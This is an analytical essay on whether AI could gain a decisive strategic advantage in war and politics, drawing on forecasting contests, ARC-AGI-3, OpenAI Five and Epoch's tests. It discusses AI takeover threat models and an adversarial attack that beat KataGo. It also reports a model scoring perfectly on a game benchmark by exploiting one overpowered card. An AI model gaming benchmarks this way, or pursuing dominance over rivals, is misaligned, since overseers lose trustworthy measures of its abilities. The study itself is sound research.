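If advanced AI makes past experience unreliable, neither AI strategists nor their human rivals will be able to rely on it. An AI strategist may then never get as good at war and politics as programs are at chess, because the records and practice it would need don't exist. But whoever learns fastest from the first few new cases may gain the advantage. A decisive strategic advantage only requires being much better than everyone else, so a strategist who is often wrong could still have one. In 2026, AI systems caught up with professional forecasters on questions about the next few months and learned to solve unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Neither test involved an opponent who adapts after past experience stops being reliable.

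### Nowhere to practise

AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself. It needed no human games because its designers gave it the exact rules, including how a game is won. A strategist facing a new kind of war has neither exact rules nor a reliable way to score a practice game. Records of past wars may be misleading, and a simulated war is only as accurate as its designers' guesses.

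In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people at most mental work, but doubt that this would help it much with plans that take years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed "strategizing" among the superpowers an AI might develop, alongside hacking and technological research. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at hacking and research, where people can judge results quickly, but to gain a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country.

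One of their reasons is that a chess program can try a move, see what follows and go back to the same position, which nobody can do with a war. Learning by trial and error also gets harder as plans get longer. Suppose a learner chooses steps at random, and each step has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete 82 per cent of ten-step plans, 13 per cent of hundred-step plans and about one in 24,000 five-hundred-step plans. If it finds out only at the end whether a plan worked, then for the longest plans it will have almost no successes to learn from.

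Another reason, according to Barak and Edelman, is that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a strategist plans, because the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. Similarly, a sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule of thumb a few days ahead, but a few months ahead it does little better than the average for the season. Barak and Edelman add that an AI with long-term plans would be competing against people who have AI tools of their own. They doubt that a firm staffed entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

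They support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, heads of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence, because voters and company boards choose leaders for many other reasons. Differences among Swedish men also can't show what a much larger gap in ability would do.

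The argument from unpredictability is better, but it counts against long plans more than against strategists. A commander can make a good decision this month, look at the result and decide again. A side that gained 2 per cent on its rivals every month would increase its relative strength 3.3 times in five years without looking more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with good AI tools would make the same monthly gains. That is true if both sides' tools are about equally good, so their conclusion depends on who has access to the best AI as well as on how unpredictable the world is.

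### When everyone starts again

One reason a break with precedent may favour the faster learner is that it removes much of the lead a general with thirty years of service normally has over a newcomer. Brodie, a civilian who had never commanded anything, told the officers of 1946 to be ready to dismiss what they had just learned in the largest war in history.

Suppose nobody has useful old cases, and each new case gives people an estimate with a typical error of 10 points. Suppose also an AI learns as much from one case as people learn from two. After four cases, people will be off by 5 points and the AI by about 3.5. After 100 cases, people will be off by 1 point and the AI by about 0.7. The AI's lead therefore shrinks from about 1.5 points soon after the break to about 0.3 points once cases are plentiful.

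A lack of precedent favours an AI strategist only if the AI can learn more from each case than people can. If the only thing known about a battle is who won, a cleverer analyst can't improve on one who already uses the record as well as possible. But a battle also produces radio logs, drone footage, repair records and interviews with prisoners. Human staff can review only a fraction of this material, so an AI that reviews all of it could learn much more from the same battle.

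Speed can matter as well. Suppose an enemy's improving countermeasures halve a weapon's hit rate every 12 days, which is roughly what happened to Excalibur on the faster of the two accounts. An army that restores the hit rate to its peak every 36 days will average 42 per cent of that peak, while an army that does so every 12 days will average 72 per cent.

However, thinking may be only a small part of those 36 days. If the army spends six days working out a fix and 30 days building and delivering it, an AI that finds the fix instantly raises the average only from 42 to 48 per cent. The faster-learner argument is therefore more convincing for software, propaganda and diplomacy, where a new idea can be used immediately, than for anything that has to be manufactured.

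### Forecasting the next few months

Forecasting contests test one skill a strategist needs, which is judging what is likely to happen. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions the professionals don't answer, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half.

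If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave it and p the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages per question:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
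| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals had given the actual outcome a 60 per cent chance, a score of −20.03 would mean the bots had given it 49 per cent, and −0.26 would mean 59.8 per cent. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual professionals were still ahead, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

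Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In spring 2026, an AI came third behind two people over about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, and AFP reported in October that no AI had won before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, compares such contests to exhibition matches and warns against treating them as proof that AI has caught up with people.

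A third comparison is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to use statistics to compare people and AI models that answered different questions at different times. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. It applies much less to Metaculus, where the human and AI teams answer the same questions within days of each other.

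The Metaculus results are good evidence about forecasts a few months ahead in a world that mostly stays the same. The spring questions covered events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or what petrol would cost in April. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Metaculus told its own bots to lean towards the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for winning the contest, but it would have been poor advice in August 1945, when atomic bombs were first used in war.

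De Neufville thinks the bots' judgement is generally worse than a person's. He attributes their advantage to doing a week's research in half an hour and supporting almost every part of a forecast with base rates. After a break with precedent, many of those base rates would no longer hold, but the bots could still research quickly. A bot from the company he works with read the Ethiopian election board's results in Amharic to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans to answer another. An AI that can do this in every country at once would notice early that the world had changed, even if it had no idea what would follow.

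### Games nobody has played before

Unfamiliar games test learning more directly, since there is little or nothing to look up. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. A player has to press buttons, see what changes, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve every game, yet the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two of those early systems and found that they often identified the effect of a single move correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked. Similarly, an officer might correctly report that a night attack worked but wrongly conclude that the enemy can't see in the dark.

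This weakness disappeared within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 on 2 September. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 per cent, and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored above 97 per cent.

The number of moves matters more here than the scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested about 500 members of the public and compared the model's moves on each level with the median for the people who finished it. In its best set-up, the model needed fewer moves on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could solve the games. The comparison is the closest thing so far to a measurement of the assumption behind the faster-learner argument, that a machine can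 get more from each new experience than people do.

The result has some limits. The people tested were ordinary members of the public, not skilled puzzle-solvers. The model's score also depended heavily on how it kept its memory. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and 99.9 per cent when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In one game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote a small program to predict where they would go, but the patrols never changed their route in response to being predicted.

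The evidence from board games is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models repeatedly play an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness and take notes. The models are unlikely to have memorised the game. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning. Scores did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below those of expert players.

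In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Finding such flaws is useful in war, where a single gap in the enemy's defences may decide a battle. But the researchers then banned the card, much as an enemy would close the gap. A better measure of strategic skill would be how quickly the model found another way to win after the ban.

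### What OpenAI Five did when the rules changed

OpenAI Five, an older program, had to cope with rules that kept changing. It learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, by playing against itself for ten months in 2018 and 2019. During that time the game's publisher often altered the characters and items, and OpenAI's engineers kept changing the program itself. To avoid retraining from scratch after each change, the engineers used a process they called surgery. They copied what the program had learned into a new version, adjusted that version so that it initially played the same way, and then continued training it under the new conditions.

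Berner, Brockman and colleagues describe about 20 of these operations in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions. The engineers then trained a new version from scratch for two months, under the final rules alone, and it beat the original in over 98 per cent of games. Earlier training had helped the original adapt to each change, but may also have left it with habits that held it back. But the new version had another advantage, because the engineers knew by then which training methods worked.

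OpenAI Five learned very slowly, from the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. It coped with rule changes because OpenAI could run the new version of the game as soon as it existed and play it millions of times. Nobody will have a copy of the new world to run after a break in real politics, which supports the argument from missing records. But the models that solved ARC-AGI-3 learned each game while playing it, in fewer moves than most people needed, so the argument that AI needs millions of practice games is much weaker now than it was in 2019.

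### Models that stop reading at a certain date

Another way to test an AI against a changed world is to train it only on texts from before a certain date and ask about what came later. Lazaridou and colleagues did a simple version of this in *Mind the Gap* (2021), training language models on news and scientific papers up to a cut-off and measuring how well they predicted later texts. The models got steadily worse as the gap between the cut-off and the texts grew, and making them bigger was not enough to fix this. Predicting the next word is very different from predicting events, but the result fits the general rule that better use of old data can't replace new data.

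The Metaculus contest included a small test of the same kind. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eleven bots on DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, and varied only how they did research. One did none, so it had to forecast the events of 2026 from the question's background notes and whatever it had learned more than a year earlier. Metaculus found that luck could explain the differences between the eleven scores. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the searches may have been poor. The result may also mean that missing a year of news does little harm to a forecaster's accuracy, which would be another sign that the questions concerned a familiar world.

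A proper test would use a model whose training data ends just before a break. A group led from the University of Zurich has built small language models with cut-offs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher could describe the atomic bomb to the 1939 model and ask how the bomb would change war between great powers. Brodie needed only a few months to work out that the ability to retaliate would matter most. If a model with no knowledge of the Cold War reached the same answer and avoided his mistake about the navy, that would be impressive evidence that AI can work out the consequences of a break.

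Such tests have their own problems. Far less text survives from before 1939 than is needed to train a leading model, so models trained only on that text will be much weaker than current ones, and their failures would prove little. A later document misdated as earlier could give away the answer. The researcher also knows what happened, and may unintentionally describe the bomb in a way that points to deterrence. Because there are only a few major breaks from precedent to ask about, one lucky answer could easily look like foresight.

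### Choosing what to try

After a break with precedent, a strategist has to come up with new ideas and decide which are worth pursuing. The research group Epoch AI tested something similar by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and judging the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average.

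Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard tests. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

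These are bad habits for anyone facing a new situation. The American planners who kept choosing Soviet factories to bomb after the hydrogen bomb arrived were reusing an existing idea, and a strategist who trusts a first attempt won't notice when it fails. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to the model family that reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. A likely explanation is that players can see at once whether a move in a game worked, while nobody can tell for months whether a research plan was good. This fits Barak and Edelman's distinction between work that people can judge quickly and work that they can't.

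However, Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and the models are improving quickly. De Neufville used to doubt that language models could forecast well because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but he changed his mind after they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. But mathematical proofs can be checked quickly, so those results don't show that AI can choose well among ideas that can't be tested soon.

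### An opponent who learns too

None of these tests includes what makes strategy hardest, which is that a successful method in war gives the enemy a reason to make it fail. Both sides have learned this in Ukraine. In the tests, no one changes the price of petrol to defeat a forecast or rewrites a puzzle's rules after a player solves it. Payne's nuclear games did put models against each other, but under rules that stayed the same.

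A superhuman player can lose to a weaker opponent that has studied it, as happened in the game of Go. KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent purely to find its weaknesses, and that opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It didn't play Go well in the ordinary sense, but won by tricking KataGo into terrible mistakes. Strong human players could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and the weakness remained even after KataGo had been trained against the attack.

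So an AI could be far better than people against ordinary opposition and still lose to someone who had found its blind spot. But the attackers had a big advantage, because they could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. A government at war wouldn't normally have a copy of its enemy's AI, unless someone had stolen it or the enemy used a model that anyone could download.

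A fairer experiment would be a war game whose rules change halfway through without warning. An AI would have full command of one side, and a team of experienced officers with ordinary AI tools would command the other, as in Barak and Edelman's two firms. Both sides would have only a few rounds to learn the new rules and could study each other's moves. If the AI's lead grew after the change, that would support the argument that AI learns faster. If the lead shrank, much of it had probably come from knowing the old rules. The organisers would need to run many games, each with a different change, because a lucky guess could decide a single game.

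Even a clear win for the AI would not show that one actor could dominate all others, because rivals might have AI that learns just as fast. Forecasting skill has spread widely so far. In the spring contest, hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots, and Metaculus could not clearly separate the top ten. But when Metaculus surveyed the bot makers, all of the ten best-placed outsiders who replied used recent models from one company, OpenAI. If a company kept a much better model to itself, its rivals would have to catch up without it.
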